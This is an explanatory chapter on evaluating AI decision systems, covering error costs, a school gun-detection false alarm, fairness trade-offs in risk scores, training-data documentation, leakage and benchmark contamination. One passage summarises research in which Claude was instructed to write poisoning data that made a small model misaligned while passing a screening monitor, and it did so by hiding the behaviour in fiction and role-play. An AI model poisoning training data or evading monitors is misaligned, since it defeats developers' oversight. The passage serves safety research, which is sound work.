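The arithmetic is easy compared with finding the costs to put into it. In the heartbeat study, the threshold depends on how likely an untreated patient is to have a stroke. At a stroke risk of 2.5% the best threshold is 38%, and at 5.5% it is 22%. Medicine at least has records of strokes. A benefits office or a school usually has to work out for itself what happens after a mistake, and can do so by asking five questions about each kind of error:

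1. Who bears the harm?
2. How severe is it, and can anyone reverse it?
3. Would anyone notice the error?
4. What does the next person in the chain do with it?
5. How can the victim appeal, and would the appeal come in time?

An incident at a Maryland school shows how much these questions matter. Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, an AI system that searches security-camera footage for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's monitoring staff review possible threats first and forward some to the school system (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), its trained safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and tell the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

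At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the system sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School with three friends and a bag of Doritos. By 7:06 safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the students' later lawsuit, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran at them, several with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. The students said one officer thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

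The harm fell on the students, who had no say in buying the system. It was severe and could easily have been irreversible. The complaint describes four Black teenagers who feared that one false move could get them killed. Allen's grandfather told The Banner that Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him.

The model's mistake was the same at 7:23 as at 7:06, when it had taken up a minute or two of three staff members' time. It became dangerous because of the next person to handle the alert. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. The school system told investigators that it had trained its principals in person but had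 no attendance records to prove it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

C_FP therefore depends on the whole system, including its staff. Suppose reviewing a false alert costs $5, one false alert in 1,000 leads to an armed response, and the school system values the harm of that response at $100,000. The average false positive then costs $105, of which $100 comes from the rare armed response. If fewer people received the alerts and only one false alert in 10,000 led to an armed response, the average would fall to $15 with no change to the model. The inspector general recommended changes of this kind, including reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training school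 executives and police twice a year.

The procedure's two thresholds also made sense. Asking a trained person to look at a picture does little harm, so it is reasonable even when a gun is unlikely. Sending armed police to a group of teenagers can do great harm, so it should require much stronger evidence. At Kenwood, armed police responded to an alert that had met only the standard for human review. A system that takes different actions at different stages needs an estimate of the harm from errors at each stage.

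Staff notice most false alarms because they review the alerts, but they learn of a missed gun only if someone finds it or fires it. The school system's records can therefore help estimate the software's precision but not its sensitivity. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. These figures suggest that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags needed a police response.

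The lawsuit cites the investigation to allege that over 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if the figure were right, it would be a false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are false. The false positive rate, the share of harmless scenes that trigger an alert, must be tiny, since more than 7,000 cameras film harmless scenes all day and produced only thousands of alerts in two years. Guns in schools are so rare that even a tiny false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave Allen's image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If the system were calibrated, nine in ten images with that score would show a gun, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's figures unless very few alerts scored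 so high.

The students had no way to contest the alert before the police arrived. The alert was cancelled, just as it would have been after a successful appeal, but the officers hadn't seen the cancellation. The students sued on 17 November 2026, almost 13 months later, and are asking for damages and an order suspending the system until the authorities improve verification and training. Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* that the defendants include Omnilert, the school system and the county, and that the case may show whether the seller of such a system can be liable for a false alarm. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review.

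The same questions apply to the opposite error, a missed gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school also had Omnilert. According to a lawsuit by an injured student, reported by WTVF, the system failed to detect the gun before the shooter fired. The harm was a death, nobody noticed the error until it was too late, and staff could not correct it because they had no alert to review.

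If a missed gun results in a death, the rule probably implies an extremely low threshold for asking trained staff to take a second look. But a low threshold helps only if the camera captures enough of the gun to raise the score. The complaint quotes a school spokesperson as explaining that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". A school that lowered its threshold after such a shooting might get many more false alarms and still miss the next distant handgun. Detecting a gun also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the person holding it, so the benefit of a true positive is limited to the harm that people can prevent once they know.

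### Comparing errors between groups

The inspector general also looked into complaints that Omnilert targeted students of colour. The report found no bias and noted that the software considers objects, not a person's race. But software that ignores race can still be biased, as the health-spending model showed. To check for bias, an evaluator has to fill in the four cells separately for each group and compare the rates.

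The best-known dispute over such a comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

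Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. In the data, from 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years and 39% of white defendants did. Imagine 1,000 people in each group and a score with a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 60% for both. (These two rates are invented.)

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
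|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Rated high risk and do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

The first group has more people who reoffend, so the score flags more of them correctly. Because precision is equal, its wrong flags rise in proportion. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate has to be higher. Chouldechova expresses this as an identity that holds for any method of flagging, where *b* is the base rate:

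false positive rate = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ unless the score's flags are never wrong. An organisation can make any two of these three rates equal across the groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) advises checking how far apart the false positive rates will be before choosing to equalise precision and sensitivity.

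Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score is the same in both groups among people who turn out positive, and likewise among people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. They can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid the trade-off.

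Since no system can satisfy every measure, an organisation has to decide which inequality matters most for its purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting with what a flag leads to. If it leads only to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, so that no group misses out on the check more than another. If it leads to detention, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, so false positive rates should be equal. If a doctor reads the score and applies one threshold to everyone, the score has to be calibrated for each group. If a welfare check delays payments, the obvious concern is wrongly flagging honest people, and Amsterdam compared wrong flags across groups when it tested its welfare-screening model.

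Chouldechova's work links error rates to penalties, which supports this approach. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. With the rates in the table, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would spend about two months longer in prison, on average, than such people in the second group. If the rating instead leads to an offer of support, the extra flags in the first group result in extra help, and the people to worry about are those the score misses.

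An organisation could equalise the false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. In the example, the first group would need a higher threshold, so a court might release a defendant from that group but detain one from the other group with the same chance of reoffending. Many people find that unfair too. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also observes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, so anyone who insists on equal rates across racial groups has to say whether men and women should have equal rates too.

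This is a good reason not to demand equal false positive rates everywhere, but unequal rates can still point to a fixable fault. A model may have a higher false positive rate for one group because it has poorer data on that group, in which case better data would reduce the gap. The base rates may also be wrong, which the impossibility results don't account for because they take the labels as given. In the COMPAS debate, "reoffending" meant being arrested again, so heavier policing of one group would raise its recorded base rate even if both groups behaved alike.

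### Pricing harms that fall on different people

The threshold rule adds everyone's costs together, so the threshold depends on who is counted. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes the usual view of lending, in which a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns. If only the lender's costs count, and we use the German figures of 5 for a default and 1 for a wrongful refusal, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. If a wrongful refusal also costs a reliable applicant 4, perhaps because a business never opens, a false positive costs 5 in total, and the threshold for the same model and applicants rises to one in two.

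One objection to including such harms is that nobody can measure them properly. The studies Chouldechova cites do vary, putting the cost of failing to identify a reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm. By the rule, those ratios give thresholds of 28% and 6%. In a population where 39% to 51% of people reoffend, a 6% threshold could class almost every defendant as high risk. Few people would accept that as a basis for detention, so the higher ratio may give too little weight to the liberty of the people detained.

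An organisation that doesn't explicitly weigh false positives against false negatives still does so implicitly when it chooses a threshold. Any threshold *t* on a calibrated score implies that a false negative is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as bad as a false positive. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk is in effect accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Similarly, an office that leaves the threshold at 50% treats delaying an honest applicant and missing a faulty application as equally bad, whether or not anyone there believes it. Writing down the ratio lets other people challenge it.

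When people can't agree on one ratio, an evaluator can test several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of whether to offer donated kidneys in the normal order or outside it, fixed seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. If a system beats the alternatives across the whole range that people consider reasonable, they can approve it without agreeing on a ratio. If it does better only at one end of that range, the decision depends on a value judgement as well as the test results.

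A deeper objection is that a total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. In the application example, 950 wrong flags at £20 each cost £19,000. The total would be the same if 940 people each lost £5 and the other ten each lost £1,430, which for someone on a low income could mean losing a home. Some people hold that small savings to many taxpayers can never justify that kind of loss to a few, however large the total savings. Others reply that the savings also pay for services that somebody may need to keep their home, so the trade-off remains even if we refuse to compare the two.

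An organisation can partly respect both views by limiting the worst harms and then minimising cost within those limits. The purpose statement for the advances model allowed at most 1 in 100 honest claimants to wait more than two extra working days. For the office with 9,500 sound applications, that allows 95 long delays. The system wrongly flags 950 of those applications, so the office could use that threshold only if staff cleared at least nine in ten of the wrong flags within two working days. If they can't work that fast, the office has to raise the threshold and miss more faults, or hire more staff.

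## What must be known about the training data, and what can it tell an evaluator?

A model learns from its training data, including its mistakes. An evaluator who knows how an organisation gathered the data can often predict how the system will fail and choose test cases accordingly. The evaluator also needs this knowledge to interpret test scores, because a score means little if the training data contained the test cases or anything that gave away the answers.

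### What to look for

The origin of the data matters because organisations often reuse data that somebody else collected for another purpose. HMRC did this with travel records, in which a missing return journey meant only that nobody had recorded one. The supplier also needs the right to use the data. Without it, the supplier may have to pay damages or withdraw the model, and its customers could lose a service they rely on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

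The training data's dates show what the model can't have learned. If a chatbot's data end in March and benefit rates change in April, it will quote the old rates unless the system supplies the new ones. A fraud model trained on requests from 2023 has no examples of methods that fraudsters have invented since.

The evaluator should also ask who is missing from the training data or rare in it. Suppose a model gets 5% of online applications wrong and 30% of paper ones. If only 2% of applications are on paper, the overall error rate is 5.5%, which hides the high error rate on paper applications. People can also be missing because nobody checked their cases. If an office has only investigated applications that looked suspicious to its staff, it has no reliable labels for the rest, and a model trained on the investigated ones may miss fraud that didn't look suspicious.

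Even a label that measures the right thing can be wrong or inconsistent. One way to check is to have two people label the same cases independently. Wan and colleagues did this for the 1,300 judgements in their index, agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. If two experienced caseworkers agree on only 70% of applications, a model trained on one caseworker's decisions will often look wrong to the other, who may start ignoring its flags.

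Before training, developers clean the data by deleting duplicates, filling gaps and removing cases they can't use. This can make a system look better than it is. For example, if they drop every incomplete application, the model may do well on a test set of complete ones and then fail when people submit incomplete ones.

Finally, an evaluator should check whether the training data included any test cases or close copies of them. If it did, the score partly measures memorization, and the system will probably do worse on new cases.

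### Datasheets, data cards and model cards

Most current documentation derives from a few proposals by researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. They proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, where the datasheet gives the component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Researchers, largely at Google, proposed model cards soon afterwards and data cards in 2022.

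| Document | Subject | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Data card | A dataset, summarised for a wider readership | Sources, collection and labelling methods, intended use, role in training and evaluation, decisions that affect performance |
| Model card | A trained model | Model details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats |

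A datasheet consists of questions for the dataset's creators. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists questions such as whether the data identify subgroups such as genders, whether the people in the data knew about the collection, and whether the processing affects future uses. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) includes maintenance among the main aspects of documentation. Maintenance matters because people often find errors in a dataset after others have started using it.

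Datasheets and model cards are most useful together. A datasheet might show that only 2% of the training applications were on paper, and the model card's results by group would show whether the model handles paper applications worse. But Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that omits basic facts about the model, such as its size.

### What developers now have to disclose

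The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Regulators have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Providers must list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%.

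The summary is mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, such as copyright holders. The Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess how diverse the data are. But it doesn't require providers to give the exact mix of sources, and it asks for the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, only in three very broad ranges. A buyer might learn that a model's data included legal documents, but not whether they made up 10% of the data or 0.01%. Providers can also leave out documents that the model looks up while answering. For a council's chatbot, those documents may matter more than the training data.

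Compliance was low but has improved. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. In August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reported finding 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and another 46 models appear to need one but lack it.

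AIAL has graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. The best grades mostly went to smaller projects, such as Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus, which got an A and an A+. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, didn't give the version. Without the version, an evaluator can't tell whether the archive was collected before or after a benchmark went online. The lab based its grades largely on how well the summaries help people exercise their rights, so even an A+ doesn't mean the data suit a buyer's task.

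The aim of California's AB 2013 is closer to an evaluator's. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that legislators wanted consumers to be able to compare systems and judge how far to trust them. CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems* explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems developers released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It exempts some systems, including those for national defence.

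Developers must post "high-level" information about their data, but Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines the term nor provides a compliance mechanism. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, reports that OpenAI posted a short summary touching on each of the law's 12 categories, while Anthropic's document was more structured. Goodwin expects other developers to base their disclosures on these two.

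The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not a law requires it. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and several others were stricter. Companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. The data properties category had the lowest average, and eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing in it.

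Twelve of the companies published results from capability tests, but none adequately disclosed how far the test items overlapped with its training data. The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before the European and Californian duties applied, so companies might score better on some indicators in a new edition. But neither law seems likely to provide the missing information about overlap, because the European template doesn't require details of specific training items and a high-level description wouldn't reveal them.

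Open models only partly solve the problem, because "open" usually means just that anyone can download the finished model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model has information in training or testing that it won't have in use. Suppose a fraud dataset has a column for the date of a formal interview. Investigators interview people only once they suspect fraud, so the model learns that a date in this column usually means fraud. It scores almost perfectly on the test cases, which also have the column filled in. But when a new request arrives, nobody has held an interview yet, so the column that best predicted fraud is empty.

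Other leaks are harder to spot. If one gang sends in 200 near-identical requests and the developer splits the data at random, some will land in the training set and some in the test set. The model can then pass the test by recognising that gang's requests, which won't help with the next gang. The developer may also fill in missing incomes using averages calculated from all the cases, which leaks information about the test cases into training. Random splits can also let a model train on cases from June and be tested on cases from May, although in use it will never have data from the future.

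Leakage has been found in hundreds of published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, compiled reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. One review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole.

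Kapoor and Narayanan also tested one case themselves, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with missing values filled in, and the fourth had given its model inputs that were stand-ins for the answer. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

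Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and someone who buys a fraud model based on a supplier's report is in much the same position. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" in which developers must argue precisely why each type of leakage is absent. They acknowledge that developers can still make false claims on the sheet, and that checking the claims requires being able to rerun the analysis. Their survey covers only scientific papers, but there is no obvious reason to expect commercial suppliers to make fewer mistakes, and outsiders have fewer chances to find them.

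### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has seen test items during training. It is mainly a problem for language models, because their developers collect text from much of the web, including pages that contain benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. A developer may copy the benchmark's own files by accident, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Question-and-answer sets used later in training may contain similar items, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise the score.

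Contamination can raise benchmark scores by a large amount. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus six benchmarks repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% across those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test. For the open model *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers searched the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched any of 208 benchmarks. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. They then removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

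A low percentage like this does not rule out serious contamination. In a collection of 10 million documents, 0.026% is 2,600, enough to include every question in a 500-question benchmark five times. Searches for matching words also miss items that have the same content in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these semantic duplicates. For example, one benchmark problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does the same thing but looks quite different.

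The researchers studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They took a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge which were duplicates. They compared its judgements with their own on 190 pairs and found that it missed some duplicates but rarely labelled a pair as duplicates when it wasn't.

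Researchers found at least one duplicate in the training data for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. When they applied developers' published cleaning methods to these duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5%. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles that Olmo's developers had used to report the model's performance. The developers have since fixed the error.

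To find out how much duplicates raise scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by as much on the other half. When duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, scores still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories hardly changed, which suggests the model got better at MuSR but not at reasoning in general.

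The last comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was barely better than chance at the detective stories to begin with. The researchers also found no MuSR duplicates in the real data they searched, so the experiment shows how contamination could affect a score but doesn't measure how much it has inflated any published one. Learning from a duplicate isn't always a problem. A programmer who wants help flattening lists benefits from a model that has seen it done many times, and the score is misleading only if a buyer takes it as evidence about unfamiliar work.

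### Is good documentation evidence of good performance?

Someone choosing between two suppliers might reasonably prefer the one with better documentation. A team that can't say who labelled its data has probably not checked the labels, and outsiders can't look for leakage in data they can't see. But good documentation is evidence of care and doesn't guarantee a good result. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test items from their data, but because they were unusually open, other people were able to find that half of a test set remained in it.

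Better documentation also doesn't reliably go with better performance across companies. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle of the table. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla listed the strongest models by their scores on a widely used index, and the top four were all closed. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and AIAL gave its European summary a C and a D+. A company's disclosure record also depends on the measure, since AIAL lists four of IBM's Granite models among those with missing summaries.

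Readers can also miss a fault that a document describes accurately. A complete datasheet for the health-spending model would have named total cost as the label, and the model would still have passed over sicker Black patients. The datasheet would have helped only if a reader had asked whether cost was a good measure of need. Documentation can give an evaluator reasons to reject a system or to test particular cases, but the evaluator still has to run the tests.

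Full access to the data wouldn't change this, because harmless-looking data can have harmful effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

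The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. Someone trying to poison a company's data normally couldn't practise against its monitor, and Anthropic has defences besides screening. The result shows that examples can each look acceptable but together have an unacceptable effect on a model, so an evaluator who has approved the data still has to test how the model behaves. It doesn't show that such data are common or that any product contains them.

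### When the supplier won't disclose the data

Many buyers will never see the training data, but a supplier that refuses to share it may still answer specific questions. A buyer can ask for the date of the newest training case, who wrote the labels, which groups had few cases, and how the supplier separated training from test data. For a model that scores cases, the buyer should also ask when each input becomes available. The answer would expose the interview-date problem, since an input that staff record after a decision can't be used to make it.

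The buyer can then test the system on cases of its own. These should be more recent than the training data, and staff should check the answers afresh instead of copying them from the file. The records must also be as they were on the day of the decision. An archive normally holds the final version of each record, including anything investigators added later, so a test on archived records can leak later information to the system even if the supplier did nothing wrong.

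The buyer also has to keep these cases private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people copy new benchmarks quickly and that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly. Running a test on a supplier's servers gives the supplier the questions, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them. The contract can also require the supplier to confirm its right to use its data and to give notice before retraining the model.

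If the buyer suspects that a language model was trained on a test's questions, it can compare the model's scores on older and newer questions. Suppose the model gets 88% of 400 questions from before its training cut-off right, and 79% of 400 later ones. Chance would rarely produce a nine-point gap between samples of this size. But the newer questions might be harder, and *LeakScale* (2026) notes that such differences often distort comparisons between seen and unseen items. So the buyer can also change the names and figures in the older questions so that the right answers change. If the score on the altered questions falls well below 88%, the model had probably memorised some of the originals.

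If the score stays at 88%, the training data may still have included questions that were the same in substance. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. A buyer that can't rule out contamination should give published scores little weight and base its decision on the private test.

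## Does a good test score show that the system will do the job?

A supplier's test can be free of leakage and contamination and still be poor evidence of how well the system will do a buyer's job, because the job may be quite different from the test. The buyer has to work out how much the score shows about performance on that job.

### From a score to a claim about use

Suppose a council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits and council tax, so that people get the help they are owed without having to phone. A supplier reports that its model correctly answered 92% of 500 multiple-choice questions on benefit rules. To treat this score as a reason to launch, the council has to accept several further claims, each of which needs a different kind of validity. In psychological testing, validity means how well the evidence supports what people conclude from a score.

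| Claim | Validity needed |
|---|---|
| The model got 92% of these 500 questions right | None, if the marking was correct |
| It would do about as well across everything residents ask about | Content validity |
| It does well because it knows the rules | Construct validity |
| Experienced advisers would approve of its answers | Criterion validity |
| They would still approve if real residents typed the questions | Ecological validity |
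| Residents would be better off if the council relied on the score | Consequential validity |

Content validity is a problem here because every English council sets its own council tax discount for working-age people on low incomes, so a national test can't cover rules that many residents will ask about. With 500 questions, chance alone could also move the score by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so a rival model that scored 90% may be just as good.

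The multiple-choice format makes the test's construct validity doubtful. A model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others, which it can't do when a resident types a question. The format can also make a model look worse than it is, for example when the model knows the rule but loses the mark for laying out its answer wrongly.

To check criterion validity, the council could put 100 old enquiries to several models and have advisers mark the answers. If the models with higher benchmark scores also get higher marks, the benchmark is a reasonable substitute for the advisers' marking. Even then, ecological validity could be poor if staff have tidied up the old enquiries so that they contain all the facts needed to answer them. In use, the chatbot has to detect when residents forget to mention their savings or ask about the wrong benefit.

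Consequential validity depends on what people do with the score. If the council closed its phone line because of the 92% score, residents who can't use a chatbot would lose access to help, even if its answers were good. If the council paid the supplier according to the score, the supplier would have a reason to train the model for the test.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. The council could therefore use the benchmark to drop a model that scored 60%, even though the 92% score couldn't justify a launch.

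### How well benchmarks are made

Researchers also use "construct validity" more broadly, to mean whether a score supports the claims people make from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way in its review of 445 benchmarks for language models.

The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that clearly didn't present a benchmark of what language models can do. The researchers had checked on a sample of 50 papers that the model's choices mostly matched people's. Twenty-nine experts went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its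 tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used only constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation | 28.5% |
| Took items only from datasets that were easy to get (convenience sampling) | 12.3% |
| Picked at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
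| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Other benchmarks used convenience samples for some of their items, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its results add another 27.0% to the 12.3%, while its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Convenience sampling matters because the items were chosen for another purpose. For example, a school mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers.

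The low figure for statistical tests should make buyers sceptical of small leads. In the council's case, a two-point difference on 500 questions could easily be luck, but most papers don't report a test that would help readers judge that. Many benchmarks are also vague about what they measure. About a fifth offered no definition, and nearly half of the definitions Bean and colleagues found were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so two suppliers could both report good harmlessness scores and mean different things.

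These percentages are approximate, because the experts often disagreed. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also predates most current tests of agents, and it counts weaknesses without measuring how much they distort the scores. A benchmark with several weaknesses might still rank models in the right order.

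### The gap between tests and use

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in pre-deployment tests and in the real world. They conclude that these tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because real tasks are more complicated.

One cited study compared language models before and after researchers trained them to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to the originals'. This is a serious problem for a buyer, since a council might well ask a supplier to add a friendly tone after the tests. In a second study, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers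 across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. That is less surprising, because almost any system or doctor would make some mistakes in so many conversations. A buyer would need to know the rate of such answers and how it compared with the alternative.

Some evidence also supports benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research showing that when a new training method or model design raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help with new real-world tasks too. This makes sense, because it is hard to improve on many different tests without getting better at something useful. But they note that narrow tests of general-purpose models often fail to predict how useful the models will be.

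These findings are compatible if benchmarks are better at ranking models than at predicting error rates. A model that leads on ten varied benchmarks is probably a better starting point than one that trails on all ten. But the council can't infer from those scores whether the chatbot will give wrong answers to 3% of residents or 15%, which it needs to know before launch.

### Testing the whole application

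To estimate its own error rate, the council has to test the chatbot as residents will use it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from a government institute, recommends that testers reach the system the same way users do, with the same documents, tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. The test version should have no connection to live systems, so that a mistake can't change anyone's records.

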